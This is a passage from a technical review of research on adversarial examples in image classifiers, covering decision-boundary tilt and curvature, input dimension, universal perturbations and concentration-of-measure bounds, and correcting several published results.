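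On Tanay and Griffin's account, the angle of the boundary is what matters. If two classes are centred at (−1, 0) and (1, 0), with almost no spread in the second coordinate, the vertical line between them separates them well, at a distance of 1 from each centre. Rotating the line by 81 degrees about its midpoint reduces that distance to 0.16. The line still separates the centres and nearly all the data, because the data barely extend in the direction of the tilt. The point on the tilted line nearest to (1, 0) is about (0.98, −0.15), so the shortest move across the boundary is almost entirely along the second coordinate, in which real examples hardly differ. In a case Tanay and Griffin work out, where the variance in that direction is a millionth of the variance in the other, tilting the boundary from 9 to 81 degrees changes the label of only 0.2% of the data.

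A tilt therefore need not lower ordinary test accuracy much, and overfitting can produce one. When Tanay and Griffin replaced 5% of the images in the black-and-white problem with pure noise, a classifier with a suitable penalty on its weights stayed within 3 degrees of the line joining the class averages. Without the penalty, the classifier fitted every noise image by tilting 87 degrees, and barely perceptible, noise-like changes then made it misclassify images. On the 3s and 7s, weakening the penalty increased the tilt from 4 degrees to 83, and test accuracy was highest in between.

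In an extreme case, a linear classifier was trained on digits that had first been "whitened", a common preprocessing step that rescales the data to have equal variance in every direction. It mislabelled only 1.5% of test digits, but a change of about 10⁻¹⁸ was enough to cause a misclassification, because the whitening had magnified directions that contained only rounding error. Random noise also caused misclassifications.

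Tanay and Griffin suggest that deep networks have a non-linear version of the same tilt. Their evidence is that the changes that fool GoogLeNet look like noise, as do those that fool overfitted linear classifiers, whereas the changes that fool a well-regularised classifier of 3s and 7s look roughly like an average 3 minus an average 7. This resemblance is suggestive, but it is far from a measurement of the tilt. *Bridging Adversarial Robustness and Gradient Interpretability* (2019) conjectures that training on adversarial examples works by removing the tilt. Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli (2026), in *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment*, list both local linearity and the position of the boundary among the proposed explanations, but still call the geometric reasons "mysterious".

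### Do more pixels make a network easier to fool?

Simon-Gabriel, Ollivier and colleagues (2018) corrected the linear argument in *First-order Adversarial Vulnerability of Neural Networks and Input Dimension*. Goodfellow and colleagues had argued that the effect of an aligned change grows in proportion to n, which assumes that the typical weight stays the same size as n grows. In practice, training starts from random weights whose typical size is proportional to 1/√n, which keeps the signal from exploding or dying out from layer to layer. The absolute values of n such weights add up to a ‖w‖₁ proportional to √n, so the effect of the aligned change grows as √n.

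They prove that the same holds at the start of training for nearly any feed-forward ReLU network, convolutional or fully connected, whatever its depth. The ℓ2 length of each score's gradient does not depend on the number of inputs. But a change of a fixed number of grey levels per pixel has a greater ℓ2 length in images with more pixels, so its effect on the scores is correspondingly larger.

This does not contradict the result for the enlarged digits. Random weights bear no relation to the images, so an ordinary image's score stays about the same size as pixels are added, while the effect of the aligned change grows. Trained weights can match the images, and then the score and the effect of the change grow together. The theorem therefore does not determine what happens after training.

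Simon-Gabriel and colleagues enlarged CIFAR-10 images to 64, 128 and 256 pixels a side by copying pixels, and trained similar convolutional networks at each size. Accuracy on unperturbed images was the same at every size, but the ℓ1 norm of the loss gradient grew with the square root of the number of pixels, and the networks became more vulnerable to adversarial perturbations. Training on adversarial examples weakened this dependence on image size. Strong enough adversarial training removed it, but by then accuracy on unperturbed images had begun to fall. The gradients were also much larger on test images than on training images, which suggests that the networks partly keep their initial gradients away from the training data.

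Galloway, Golubeva and colleagues (2019), in *Batch Normalization is a Cause of Adversarial Vulnerability*, dispute that the dependence is inherent. The group, which includes Tanay, blames batch normalisation for making the initial pattern persist through training. On enlarged MNIST digits, a linear classifier with weight decay tuned to each image size kept 96% to 100% of its original accuracy under attack. They then trained networks with two hidden layers and measured accuracy after a search with a fixed ε:

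| Image width | Neither | Batch normalisation only | Weight decay only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 28 | 66.7% | 22.9% | not given | not given |
| 56 | 53.2% | 8.6% | 87.9% | 66.2% |
| 84 | 47.6% | 6.1% | 87.9% | 65.1% |

Batch normalisation greatly reduces accuracy under attack here, but it cannot be the whole cause of the decline with image size, because accuracy also falls in the column without it. Weight decay makes accuracy under attack similar across image sizes, though only two sizes were tested for these networks. The two groups disagree less than their titles suggest, since both found that strong enough regularisation removes the dependence on image size. Galloway and colleagues lost less ordinary accuracy, which fell from 98.3% to 97.0% at width 84 when they used weight decay without batch normalisation.

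Enlarging a small image adds pixels but no detail, so neither experiment establishes what happens with real high-resolution photographs. Simon-Gabriel and colleagues found much the same dependence when they shrank ImageNet photographs instead. Malekzadeh Goradel, Pancino and colleagues also used real images in *The Role of Input Dimensionality in the Emergence and Targeted Control* (2026). They found that larger images are easier to attack but did not establish why.

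## The decision boundary around CIFAR-10 test images

A linear classifier's boundary between two classes is flat, so its position and angle describe it completely, but a deep network's boundary can bend. It might come near an image only at the tip of a narrow spike, leaving the image safe in nearly every other direction, or it might bend around the image and be close in many directions. Paiton, Schultheiss and colleagues (2026), in *The geometry of neural network decision boundaries*, measured the distance to the boundary in up to 50 perpendicular directions around each of 100 CIFAR-10 test images. Earlier researchers had measured the distance to the boundary's nearest point, the distance within random slices of image space, and the distance along a few directions in which the boundary is close to most images.

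### The nearest point

*DeepFool* (Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and Frossard, 2015) searches for the nearest boundary point by treating every score as linear around the current image. Under this approximation, the distance to each boundary is the gap between two scores divided by the length of the gap's gradient, and the search steps to the nearest boundary. The scores are not linear, so the step usually misses, and the search recomputes the gradients at the new point and steps again until the label changes.

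Suppose the margin at position x along some line is 1/x − 0.5, which reaches zero at x = 2. Starting from x = 1, DeepFool's steps land on 1.5, 1.875 and 1.992. Because the steps can keep falling slightly short of the boundary, DeepFool lengthens the total change by 2% at the end, which moves the final point past the boundary to 2.012.

On one CIFAR-10 network, DeepFool found changes whose ℓ2 norm averaged 2.3% of the image's norm. The 2013 search gave 2.4% but took more than 50 seconds per image, compared with 1.1 seconds for DeepFool. The fast gradient sign method gave 12%, but that comparison is somewhat unfair because Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues used a single ε for all images, large enough to fool the network on 90% of them, so most images received a bigger change than necessary.

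DeepFool takes the step that looks best at the moment, so it may not find the smallest change that crosses the boundary, as its inventors note. However, *Investigating Decision Boundaries of Trained Neural Networks* (2019) found that even the first linear approximation often points in a direction that gives an accurate estimate of the distance to the boundary.

### Random slices

Fawzi, Moosavi-Dezfooli and Frossard (2016), in *Robustness of classifiers*, asked how far away the boundary is for someone who can change an image only within a random slice of image space. Let d be the number of inputs, m the number of dimensions in the slice and r the boundary distance. If the boundary is flat, the best direction within the slice is the one closest to the perpendicular. A random slice captures about m/d of the perpendicular's squared length, so each unit of movement within the slice covers only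 √(m/d) of a unit towards the boundary. The distance within the slice is therefore about

r · √(d/m).

Along a single random direction (m = 1), the change needed to alter the label is about √d times as long as the shortest one, or 55 times for CIFAR-10, though this factor varies a lot between directions. The same factor separates random from aligned changes in a linear classifier. In a random 31-dimensional slice, which has only 1% of the dimensions, the change needs to be just ten times as long as the shortest one. An attacker limited to a small, randomly chosen part of the image space can therefore still cause misclassification with a fairly small change. Fawzi and colleagues illustrated this by building a perturbation entirely from faint copies of the words "NIPS", "SPAIN" and "2016", which changed a photograph's label to "pineapple".

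Fawzi and colleagues tested the formula on four networks, with 1,000 images for each. In slices with 1% of the dimensions, the measured distance to the boundary averaged 1.04 to 1.10 times the predicted one. The proof also covers curved boundaries, but only if they curve very gently. For slices of that size, a ball with a radius at least 500 times the boundary distance has to fit against the boundary on either side, at every point. They could not check this condition in so many dimensions, so they drew two-dimensional cross-sections. The boundary looked almost flat in these, except at corners where the boundaries with two different classes met.

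### Measuring curvature

A circle of radius R has curvature 1/R, so smaller circles curve more sharply. A straight line has zero curvature. A surface can curve differently in different directions. For example, a cylinder of radius R has two principal curvatures, 1/R around its circumference and 0 along its length. A CIFAR-10 network's decision boundary has one dimension fewer than the 3,072-dimensional image space, so it has 3,071 principal curvatures at each point.

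The principal curvatures are the eigenvalues of a matrix called the shape operator, which describes how the boundary's perpendicular turns as one moves along the boundary. On a sphere of radius R centred on the origin, the perpendicular of length one at a point p is p/R, so a small step t along the surface changes it by t/R. The shape operator therefore multiplies every such step by 1/R (the sign is a matter of convention), and all its eigenvalues are 1/R. On a cylinder of radius R, a step around the circumference turns the perpendicular and a step along the length does not, so the eigenvalues are 1/R and 0.

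Curvature affects how far the boundary is from an image in directions other than that of the nearest boundary point. Suppose an image lies inside a circular boundary of radius R, at distance r from the nearest point. The boundary is √(2Rr − r²) away at right angles to the direction of that point. If r is 0.1, this distance is 0.44 for R = 1 and 0.2 for R = 0.25. A line at right angles never reaches a flat boundary. Researchers usually call the curvature positive when the boundary bends around the image, as this circle does, and negative when it bends away.

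### One perturbation for most images

In *Universal adversarial perturbations*, Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and colleagues (2016) looked for a single change that would alter a network's label for most images. They started with a change of zero and went through a set of training images. Whenever the current change failed to alter an image's label, they used DeepFool to find the smallest addition that would, added it, and brought the total back within the permitted size.

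Such changes were fitted to 10,000 ImageNet photographs, with each pixel value allowed to move by at most 10 grey levels. On 50,000 other photographs, they altered between 78% and 94% of the labels, depending on which of six networks was attacked. (Some of these labels were already wrong, so these are not error rates.) The change computed for the VGG-19 network also altered 54% to 74% of the labels given by the other five. Training a network further on images with such changes reduced the share of its labels that a newly computed change altered only from 94% to 76%.

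In *Analysis of universal adversarial perturbations*, Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and colleagues (2017) considered two explanations for why a single small perturbation can make a network misclassify many images. The first is that the boundary is flat near each image and its perpendiculars near different images all lie in a space with few dimensions. In deep networks, the perpendiculars do cluster in a smaller space, but it has too many dimensions to explain why such small perturbations work. The second is that the boundary bends around many images along the same few directions.

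To test the second explanation, they found the directions in which the boundary curved most strongly, on average, near 100 CIFAR-10 training images. They then drew random vectors from the space spanned by those directions. These vectors were a fifth as long as ordinary random noise must be to fool the network on most images, yet they changed the labels of nearly 85% of new images. Random vectors from the space of perpendiculars changed far fewer labels, which is good evidence that the shared curvature matters. The shared curvature also explains why further training helped so little. The space of strongly curved directions contains many effective vectors that are nearly perpendicular to one another, so a network can learn to resist some of them and still be fooled by others.

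*With Friends Like These, Who Needs Adversaries?* (2018) confirmed that different images largely share these directions and found that networks rely on them to tell classes apart. Curvature is not harmful in itself, though. *Optimism in the Face of Adversity* (2020) points out that how easily a perturbation can cause an image to be misclassified depends on the image's distance to the boundary, whatever the boundary's shape.

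### Fifty directions around each image

Paiton and colleagues looked for directions specific to each image. They first search for the shortest change that makes the network mislabel the image, then for the shortest such change at right angles to the first, then for the shortest at right angles to both, and so on. Each search minimises

1 / loss(x + δ) + c · ‖δ‖,

where x is the image, δ is the change and the loss measures error relative to the correct label. The first term shrinks as the network becomes more wrong, and a binary search sets the constant c. The changed image must get a wrong label, every pixel value must stay between 0 and 1, and δ must be perpendicular to all the earlier changes.

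Some earlier studies clipped pixels to keep them in range after perturbing an image, but clipping changes the direction of the perturbation. Paiton and colleagues repeated two of these procedures on 100 handwritten digits and found that no two of the resulting vectors were still exactly perpendicular.

Fifty perpendicular changes define a 50-dimensional slice of image space centred on the image. To find where the boundary lies between these changes, the team measured the distance to it along 100 random directions in slices of increasing dimension. They used two residual networks, ResNet-50 and the larger WideResNet-70-16, whose layers each add a correction to their input. They tested an ordinary version of each network and an adversarially trained version, which had also learned from adversarial examples.

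The paper gives each ResNet-50's accuracy after changes of several lengths along the first ten directions. Dividing by the network's ordinary accuracy gives the number of images, out of 100, for which the boundary was within that distance:

| Training | ℓ2 distance | Direction 1 | Direction 2 | Direction 5 | Direction 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.1 | 46 | 34 | 17 | 12 |
| Ordinary | 0.25 | 98 | 95 | 92 | 89 |
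| Ordinary | 0.5 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Adversarial | 0.5 | 28 | 7 | 4 | 4 |
| Adversarial | 1 | 60 | 40 | 28 | 19 |
| Adversarial | 2 | 97 | 94 | 85 | 81 |

An ℓ2 distance of 0.25 corresponds to changing every pixel value by slightly more than one grey level. For the ordinary network, a change of this size reached the boundary in the tenth direction for 89 of the 100 images.

Paiton and colleagues found 50 directions to the boundary for every image. Flat boundaries could not produce this result, because a linear classifier with ten classes has at most nine boundaries around an image, one for each other class, and the search would run out of directions after nine. The distance to the boundary grew slowly with each new direction, with the largest increases over the first few. Between the directions, the boundary was usually only a little farther away than along them, but occasionally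 much farther. The changes to the image became noticeable to the eye at around the twentieth direction for the adversarially trained network, and only beyond the fiftieth for the ordinary one.

The curvature measurements cover 50 of the images and ten directions per image. The boundary curved much more within the slices found by the search than within random slices, which is consistent with the nearly flat random slices reported in 2016. Every boundary point had both positive and negative principal curvatures. For the ordinary network, their average tended to be negative, as *Classification regions of deep neural networks* (2017) had also reported.

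The negative average curvature is a little surprising. If the boundary bends away from the image, a line from the image at right angles to the shortest path can meet the boundary only where the boundary turns back farther out. Some of the 50 directions may therefore reach different stretches of boundary. The curvature values can't be used to tell whether they do, because curvature describes the boundary only close to a given point.

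Adversarial training moved the boundary farther away and made it flatter. Architecture mattered much less. The two ordinary networks had nearly the same boundary distances. But both architectures are residual networks, and the curvature results for the larger one come from only eight directions for each of ten images, so it is unclear whether the finding extends to very different designs. The team also used only one copy of each CIFAR-10 network, which they considered sufficient because digit networks trained from five random starts had given similar results.

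Paiton and colleagues also argue that earlier formulas for curvature were wrong, because they gave incorrect answers for spheres. This seems overstated for the one that Poole and colleagues used in 2016. On a sphere of radius 1 in ten dimensions, its average error was 0.1. Nine correct values of 1 and one extra 0 would produce exactly that error, and the same pattern holds for every sphere in the test. The extra zero belongs to the direction perpendicular to the boundary, and it would hardly matter among the 3,072 values for a CIFAR-10 image. A formula printed in Moosavi-Dezfooli's 2019 thesis fails much more seriously, because it does not scale the gradient to length one.

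As printed, the new formula also seems to have an error, a wrong index in a term with mixed second derivatives. The sphere test could not have revealed it, because those derivatives are zero for a sphere. The error has no effect if one first rotates the coordinates so that the gradient lies along the last axis. The paper suggests changing coordinates but doesn't specify which change to make.

### Isolated errors and sharp spikes

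Paiton and colleagues conclude that their results refute two earlier hypotheses. The first, which they attribute to the pocket conjecture of Szegedy and colleagues, is that adversarial examples are isolated. The second, which they attribute to a 2019 paper by Yu and colleagues, is that adversarial examples come from sharp protrusions of the boundary.

The results are evidence that the errors are not isolated, as others had already found by 2015. But the pocket conjecture also held that random sampling would rarely hit the errors, and the results don't contradict that. A 50-dimensional slice has no volume in a 3,072-dimensional space, so errors could be common throughout the slice and random noise would still almost never land on one. The method also locates the boundary but doesn't measure how far the region of wrong labels extends beyond it. On handwritten digits, Paiton and colleagues themselves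 noticed that most adversarial examples lay in a thin region between the boundary and the edge of the permitted pixel range.

The evidence against spikes is stronger. In 50 dimensions, a random direction is typically more than 80 degrees away from any given axis, so it would miss a narrow spike along that axis. If the boundary came close only at such spikes, it would be much farther away in random directions, but mostly it was not. However, the team counted only boundary points where every pixel value was still in range, which excluded up to 60% of the sampled directions for the ordinary network. If the boundary tends to be farther away in the excluded directions, the true distances grow faster than the reported ones.

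The choice of images probably matters less. The networks classified all 100 images correctly, so the sample excludes any already on the wrong side of the boundary. Including harder images would, if anything, have made the boundary look closer.

The curvature results are less general than the distance results because measuring curvature limits the choice of activation function. Principal curvatures require second derivatives. In a ReLU network, these are zero within each linear region and do not exist at the creases between regions, so the decision boundary bends only at the creases. Paiton and colleagues therefore trained networks with the smooth ELU activation instead, and report that this had little effect on accuracy. Their measurements show that smooth networks can have gently curved boundaries, but do not rule out sharp creases in ReLU networks, a question they leave to future work.

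### Adding pixels that never change

Tanay and Griffin had attributed adversarial examples to boundaries that tilt along directions in which real images hardly vary. In *A Geometric Probe of the Accuracy-Robustness Trade-off*, Bai, Wang and colleagues (2026) added directions in which the training images do not vary at all. They spread the pixels of each CIFAR-10 image over a grid five times as wide and high and filled the gaps with a constant, so 24 of every 25 pixels carried no information. A ResNet-18 trained on the expanded images classified 95.63% of test images correctly, compared with 90.47% for one trained on the originals.

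Bai and colleagues then searched for adversarial examples, allowing every pixel value, including the inserted ones, to change by up to 8/255. Accuracy fell to 0.00%. When they reset the inserted pixels to their constant before classification, accuracy recovered to 88.11% against a 20-step gradient search and 86.25% against AutoAttack, a standard suite of strong searches. Four constants and two repeating patterns gave similar results. They conclude that training achieves the higher accuracy by creating sharp boundaries along the inserted pixels.

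The experiment shows that most of the damage came through the inserted pixels. It does not show that the extra accuracy reduced robustness, because the network trained on the original images was barely robust to begin with (its accuracy was 0.07% under the gradient search and 0.01% under AutoAttack). The recovered figures are not robust accuracies, because the searches did not account for the reset, as Bai and colleagues acknowledge. A simpler ten-step search left an accuracy of only 60.02% after the reset. A weaker search can do more damage here if more of its effect happens to come through the original pixels.

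It is also unclear why accuracy rose. The network's first layer moves two pixels at a time, which discards a lot of detail from a 32 × 32 image and much less from a 160 × 160 one. Enlarging the images by copying pixels would help separate the effect of this lost detail from the effect of the constant pixels.

The network may be sensitive to inserted pixels because a convolutional layer applies the same weights across the whole grid, so the weights needed for the original pixels also respond to any change in the inserted ones. Even if the network were equally sensitive to every pixel, most of the damage would come through the inserted pixels, because they make up 96% of the grid.

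The results for other grid sizes fit this explanation. When the grid was twice as wide and high as the original image, resetting the inserted pixels had almost no effect, and accuracy under the gradient search stayed at 0.01%. Changes to the original pixels alone were enough to make the network misclassify images. The first layer moves two pixels at a time, so on this grid some of its weights only multiply inserted zeros. Those weights get no training signal, and weight decay shrinks them until the network almost ignores the inserted pixels, so a search has to change the original ones.

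Bai and colleagues instead attribute the weak recovery to uneven sampling of the grid, which they say occurs when the expansion factor is a multiple of the first layer's step. But recovery was just as poor with an expansion factor of two and a step of four, which does not meet that condition. In that network, too, the inserted pixels are multiplied only by weights that are never applied to an original pixel.

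## How much of image space a network assigns to each class

The measurements around CIFAR-10 test images describe the space close to particular photographs. Researchers have also asked how much of the entire input space a classifier assigns to each class, and how much it misclassifies. In hundreds or thousands of dimensions, a region can have almost no volume and still come close to nearly every point.

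### Two concentric spheres

In *The Relationship Between High-Dimensional Geometry and Adversarial Examples*, Gilmer, Metz and colleagues (2018) chose a task whose data they could describe exactly. Every input is a point in 500 dimensions on one of two spheres centered at the origin, with radii 1 and 1.3, and the classifier has to tell which sphere the point is on. Comparing the point's distance from the origin with any fixed number between 1 and 1.3 classifies every input correctly.

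"Adversarial Spheres" describes a ReLU network with two hidden layers of 1,000 units, trained on 50 million random points from two concentric spheres. The network made no errors on 20 million new points. The researchers then searched for errors by moving a point along the gradient that raised the loss and returning it to its sphere after each step. This kept the point in its true class, so any change in the network's label was an error. Starting from random points on the inner sphere, the search found an error at an average distance of 0.18, while the closest two of 10,000 random points on that sphere were 1.25 apart. All these errors lie on the spheres that the data come from, which is evidence against the idea that adversarial examples arise only where a search leaves the region of real data.

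A simpler network, whose hidden units square their inputs, shows how this can happen. Its boundary is an ellipsoid. After a rotation of the coordinates, it assigns a point z to the inner sphere when

α₁z₁² + α₂z₂² + … + α₅₀₀z₅₀₀² < 1,

and it is right everywhere only if every α lies between 1/1.3² (about 0.59) and 1. After training on a million points, its error rate was too low to measure, but most of the 500 coefficients were outside that range (the paper gives both 325 and 394). Each squared coordinate of a random point on the inner sphere is about 1/500, so the sum comes out close to the average coefficient, which was acceptable. Only a point that lies unusually far along the axes with wrong coefficients gets the wrong label.

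With unlimited fresh data, the same network learned a perfect boundary. But when Gilmer and colleagues initialized it with correct coefficients, it had adversarial examples again after 1,000 training steps. This training lowered the average loss but raised the worst-case loss.

They also proved a limit that applies to any classifier. If it mislabels a fraction μ of the inner sphere in n dimensions, the average distance from a random point to the nearest error is at most about

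Φ⁻¹(1 − μ)/√n,

where Φ⁻¹(1 − μ) is the number of standard deviations that a normally distributed variable exceeds with probability μ. The arrangement that keeps errors farthest away gathers them into a cap around one pole. Nearly all the surface of a high-dimensional sphere is close to the equator, so even a cap with 1% of the surface has its edge near the equator. For 500 dimensions and 1% errors, the limit is 2.33/22.4, or 0.10. Doubling that distance requires an error rate of about 1 in 600,000. In tests of 60 networks of three designs, the measured distances were close to the limit.

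The limit does not constrain a classifier that makes no errors. Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues describe the spheres as a case in which even an optimal classifier has adversarial examples, but the perfect boundary has none on the spheres. *A Spectral View of Adversarially Robust Features* (2018) gives a method that produces a nearly perfect and robust classifier for this task from a modest amount of data.

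It is unclear how far the result extends to images. Gilmer and colleagues constructed a region that contains 1% of MNIST digits and lies at an average ℓ2 distance of 6.59 from a digit. An ordinary convolutional network that mislabelled 0.7% of digits had errors at an average distance of only 1.3. A small error rate therefore does not by itself explain why the network's errors are so close to the digits.

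### Concentration of measure

The limit on the sphere is an example of concentration of measure, a property of many high-dimensional spaces where nearly all the volume lies close to any set that fills half the space. Images with n pixel values between 0 and 1 form an n-dimensional cube. A plane divides this cube into images with an average pixel value below 0.5 and those with an average above 0.5. For a random image, the distance to that plane has a standard deviation of 0.29 regardless of the number of pixels, so almost every image in one half is within a distance of 1 from the other half.

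*Are adversarial examples inevitable?* (Shafahi, Huang and colleagues, 2018) shows that at least 99.3% of the unit cube lies within an ℓ2 distance of 1 of any set that fills half of it, however complicated the set's shape. In a cube with CIFAR-10's 3,072 dimensions, two random points are typically 22.6 apart, and a change of length 1 spread evenly over the image alters each pixel value by less than five grey levels.

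Suppose a classifier gives every point of the cube a label, and one class receives at most half of the volume. The other labels fill at least half, so nearly every point is close to one of them. If the images of that class were spread evenly over the cube, at least 99.3% would either be misclassified or have an adversarial example within a distance of 1. Real images are not spread evenly. Let U be the highest density of the class anywhere, relative to an even spread. The share of its images that are misclassified or have an adversarial example within ε is then at least

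1 − U · e^(−πε²)/(2πε).

(The published theorem has 2π in the exponent, a slip that Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues corrected from the proof.)

This result covers perfect classifiers too, because Shafahi and colleagues count any change of label, even when the image has really changed class and the new label is correct. A class can avoid the bound only if U is enormous, meaning its images are concentrated in a tiny part of the cube. A classifier could also avoid the bound by assigning a "don't know" label to most of the cube, but an attacker could then move images into that region.

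Fawzi, Fawzi and Fawzi (2018), in *Adversarial vulnerability for any classifier*, assume instead that all images come from a generator, a function with Lipschitz constant L that turns a list of d normally distributed random numbers into an image. If a classifier assigns no more than half of the images to any one class, at least 83% of images are within 2L of another generated image that it labels differently. If the images are scaled to have the same average Euclidean norm as the lists of random numbers, about √d, a change of 2L is small relative to the image when d is large and L is not.

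The theorem would also apply to human vision. The three authors point out that if people really do resist small changes, a smooth generator with very many random inputs cannot accurately describe natural images. Their numerical limits are also loose. For a CIFAR-10 generator with 100 random inputs, a quarter of the images must have adversarial changes no longer than 10% of the image's own length. The corresponding measured figure was about 0.02% for the ordinary networks they tested and 0.2% for an adversarially trained one. These networks could be far more robust before reaching the limit, so the limit does not explain their fragility.

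*The Curse of Concentration in Robust Learning* (2018) extends the argument about errors on the sphere to any sufficiently concentrated space, where no classifier with a fixed error rate, such as 1%, can be robust. *Empirically Measuring Concentration* (2019) estimates how concentrated real datasets are and concludes that concentration is not the only reason existing classifiers are vulnerable.

### Photographs at different resolutions

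Shafahi and colleagues doubted that the number of pixels was the main cause. They proved that when digits are enlarged by copying pixels, the best possible classifier can tolerate the same change per pixel as before. They also compared CIFAR-10 with digits enlarged to 56 × 56, which have nearly the same number of inputs. CIFAR-10 classifiers were much easier to fool, even after adversarial training. They attributed this to the greater variety of CIFAR-10 images, which occupy more of the cube.

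In June 2026, Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues tested the assumptions at several resolutions on photographs of vegetable seeds, photographs of food, and AI-generated pictures classified according to which program made them. *Adversarial Examples Might be Avoidable* (2023) had shown that a robust classifier can exist only if at least one class has most of its probability in a region whose volume shrinks exponentially with the number of inputs. Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues checked this condition by estimating the volume of a box around each class, with sides along the directions in which the images vary most and least.

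The boxes were extremely small. For the seeds at 32 × 32 pixels, a typical class had a volume of about e^(−0.80 × 3,072), or 10^(−1,067) of the cube. U must then be at least 10^1,067, and the bound of Shafahi and colleagues gives no guarantee for ε below about 28, which is more than the typical distance between two random points in the cube. At 96 × 96 pixels, ε would have to be about 160, close to the cube's longest diagonal of 166.

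The second estimate is probably too extreme. A box in 27,648 dimensions needs more than 27,648 images, so the researchers made at least 30,000 per class, mostly by altering copies of a few hundred originals. With so few independent images, the box is too thin in many directions. Still, the correction would have to be enormous to make the bound informative.

A tiny class volume makes a robust classifier possible but does not guarantee one, because the classes must also lie far enough apart. In experiments by Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues, robustness per pixel fell as resolution rose. They trained 192 networks, using four architectures, four defence options (including no defence) and four resolutions for each dataset. They then measured the mean squared change per pixel value enough to fool a network on 90% of the images it had classified correctly. The table converts their figures for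 the most robust network at the lowest and highest resolutions.

| Dataset | Typical change per pixel value, 64 × 64 | Typical change per pixel value, 400 × 400 | ℓ2 length, 64 × 64 | ℓ2 length, 400 × 400 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seeds | 6.6 grey levels | 1.7 grey levels | 2.9 | 4.6 |
| Food | 4.5 grey levels | 1.9 grey levels | 2.0 | 5.2 |
| AI-generated pictures | 2.2 grey levels | 0.4 grey levels | 0.9 | 1.2 |

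The mean squared change per pixel was smaller for the larger images by a factor of about 6 to 23, but the total ℓ2 length was greater because they have 39 times as many pixels. Whether the larger images are easier to attack therefore depends on the measure, although the change per pixel is closer to what a person would notice.

The number of inputs to the network cannot be the whole cause. Some of the networks used CLIP, a model trained to match images with captions, which resizes every image to 224 × 224. On the food photographs, the mean squared change needed to fool the undefended CLIP network still fell more than sixfold between the lowest and highest resolutions. Finer detail in the images, or finer changes available to the search, may account for part of the trend. Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues do not settle whether the trend comes mainly from the geometry and the data or from the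 architecture of the networks.

Changes found by searching for a particular wrong label had, on average, a mean squared size 2.2 to 3.9 times that of changes found when any wrong label would do, which makes them only 1.5 to 2 times as long. Regions belonging to many different classes must therefore lie near a typical image.

### The images that a network confidently assigns to a class

Salvatore and colleagues proposed in March 2026 that these regions are close to everything because each of them extends in nearly every direction of image space. They study the set of all possible images to which a network gives a class more than 90% probability:

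{x in the cube : p(class | x) > 0.9}.

They call this set the network's "perceptual manifold" for the class, but this report uses the term "class set". For the class "cat", it includes any pattern of pixels that the network confidently labels "cat", so most of its members need not look like anything.

To sample the class set, they start from an image of uniform random noise and repeatedly change it in the direction that raises the log-probability of the class, setting any pixel value that leaves the permitted range to the nearest limit. They stop when the probability of the class passes 90%. They repeat this from a million noise images to get a million members of the set.

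They then estimate the dimension of the samples in two ways. The participation ratio uses the variances λ₁, λ₂, … of the samples along their principal directions:

(λ₁ + λ₂ + …)² / (λ₁² + λ₂² + …).

If the samples vary equally in ten directions and not at all in the others, the ratio is 10. If they vary in two directions with variances of 9 and 1, the ratio is 100/82, or about 1.2, because most of the variance is in one direction.

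The other estimate compares each sample's distances to its nearest and second-nearest neighbours. Volume grows so quickly with distance in high dimensions that the second neighbour is barely farther away than the first. In 20 dimensions the median ratio of the two distances is 1.035, and in 500 dimensions it is 1.0014. This method underestimates the dimension unless the number of samples grows exponentially with it, so its results for class sets are lower bounds.

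| Network | Inputs | Participation ratio, class set | Participation ratio, natural images | Neighbour estimate, class set | Neighbour estimate, natural images |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| WideResNet-28-10 on CIFAR-10 | 3,072 | about 3,060 | about 10 | at least 500 | about 20 |
| CLIP, small images, "a photo of a cat" | 3,072 | 2,650 | 10 | at least 412 | 21 |
| CLIP, full-size images | 150,528 | over 135,000 | about 20 | at least 3,450 | about 45 |
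| ResNet-50 on ImageNet | 150,528 | over 130,000 | about 20 | not given | not given |

CLIP has no fixed list of classes, so a class set here contains the images whose similarity to a caption is at least 0.6, where 1 is a perfect match. As a control, Salvatore and colleagues used the nonsense caption "kjdbfkw hsafj asjf gjkbg". Its class set had about the same dimension as those of meaningful captions such as "a photo of a bedroom", and samples from all of these sets looked like noise. Ordinary photographs typically have a similarity of only about 0.3 to a matching caption, so the class set for "a photo of a bedroom" excludes typical photographs of bedrooms.

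The dimension estimates in these results describe how evenly the samples spread out, which differs from dimension in the ordinary geometric sense. A network's probabilities are continuous, so if it gives an image more than 90% probability of belonging to a class, it does the same for every image in a small region around it. In the geometric sense, each class's set of such images for a CIFAR-10 network therefore has all 3,072 dimensions (apart from any part on the surface of the cube).

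Some of the samples' spread also comes from the noise they started as. A million images of uniform noise would have a participation ratio of about 3,063. When a network is easy to fool, the search reaches the class after changing the noise only slightly, so a participation ratio near 3,060 is almost inevitable. The figure still indicates that each class set comes close to nearly every noise image, but the dimension was supposed to explain that closeness.

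### From dimension to distance

Salvatore and colleagues connect dimension to distance with a simplified model. They replace the class set with a solid ellipsoid that extends in d of the D dimensions and has no thickness in the others, and they place its centre at random in the cube. The expected squared distance from a random point to the ellipsoid is approximately

(D − d)/6 + max{0, √(d/6) − R}²,

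where R is the root mean square of the ellipsoid's radii. The first term is the distance in the directions where the ellipsoid is flat, and each of these directions adds 1/6, the average squared difference between two random pixel values. The second term is how far the point lies beyond the ellipsoid's edge in the remaining directions.

For CIFAR-10, the radii are drawn evenly from between 6 and 30, so R is about 19.3. With d = 20, the first term is 3,052/6, or about 509, and the second is zero. The distance is the square root of 509, or about 22.6, which is about the same as the distance between two random points. With d = 3,060, the first term is 2 and the second is (22.6 − 19.3)², or about 11, so the squared distance is about 13 and the distance is about 3.6.

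Salvatore and colleagues quote a squared distance of about 50 at full dimension, but the formula gives 11 because it treats the ellipsoid as a sphere. An exact calculation with unequal radii gives about 50, because many points lie well outside the ellipsoid along its short axes. Both values correspond to a distance of several units in the model, whereas Salvatore and colleagues set out to explain changes that people cannot see. For the ordinary CIFAR-10 network that Paiton and colleagues measured, a change of 0.25 reached the boundary for 98 of 100 images.

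### Cause or companion

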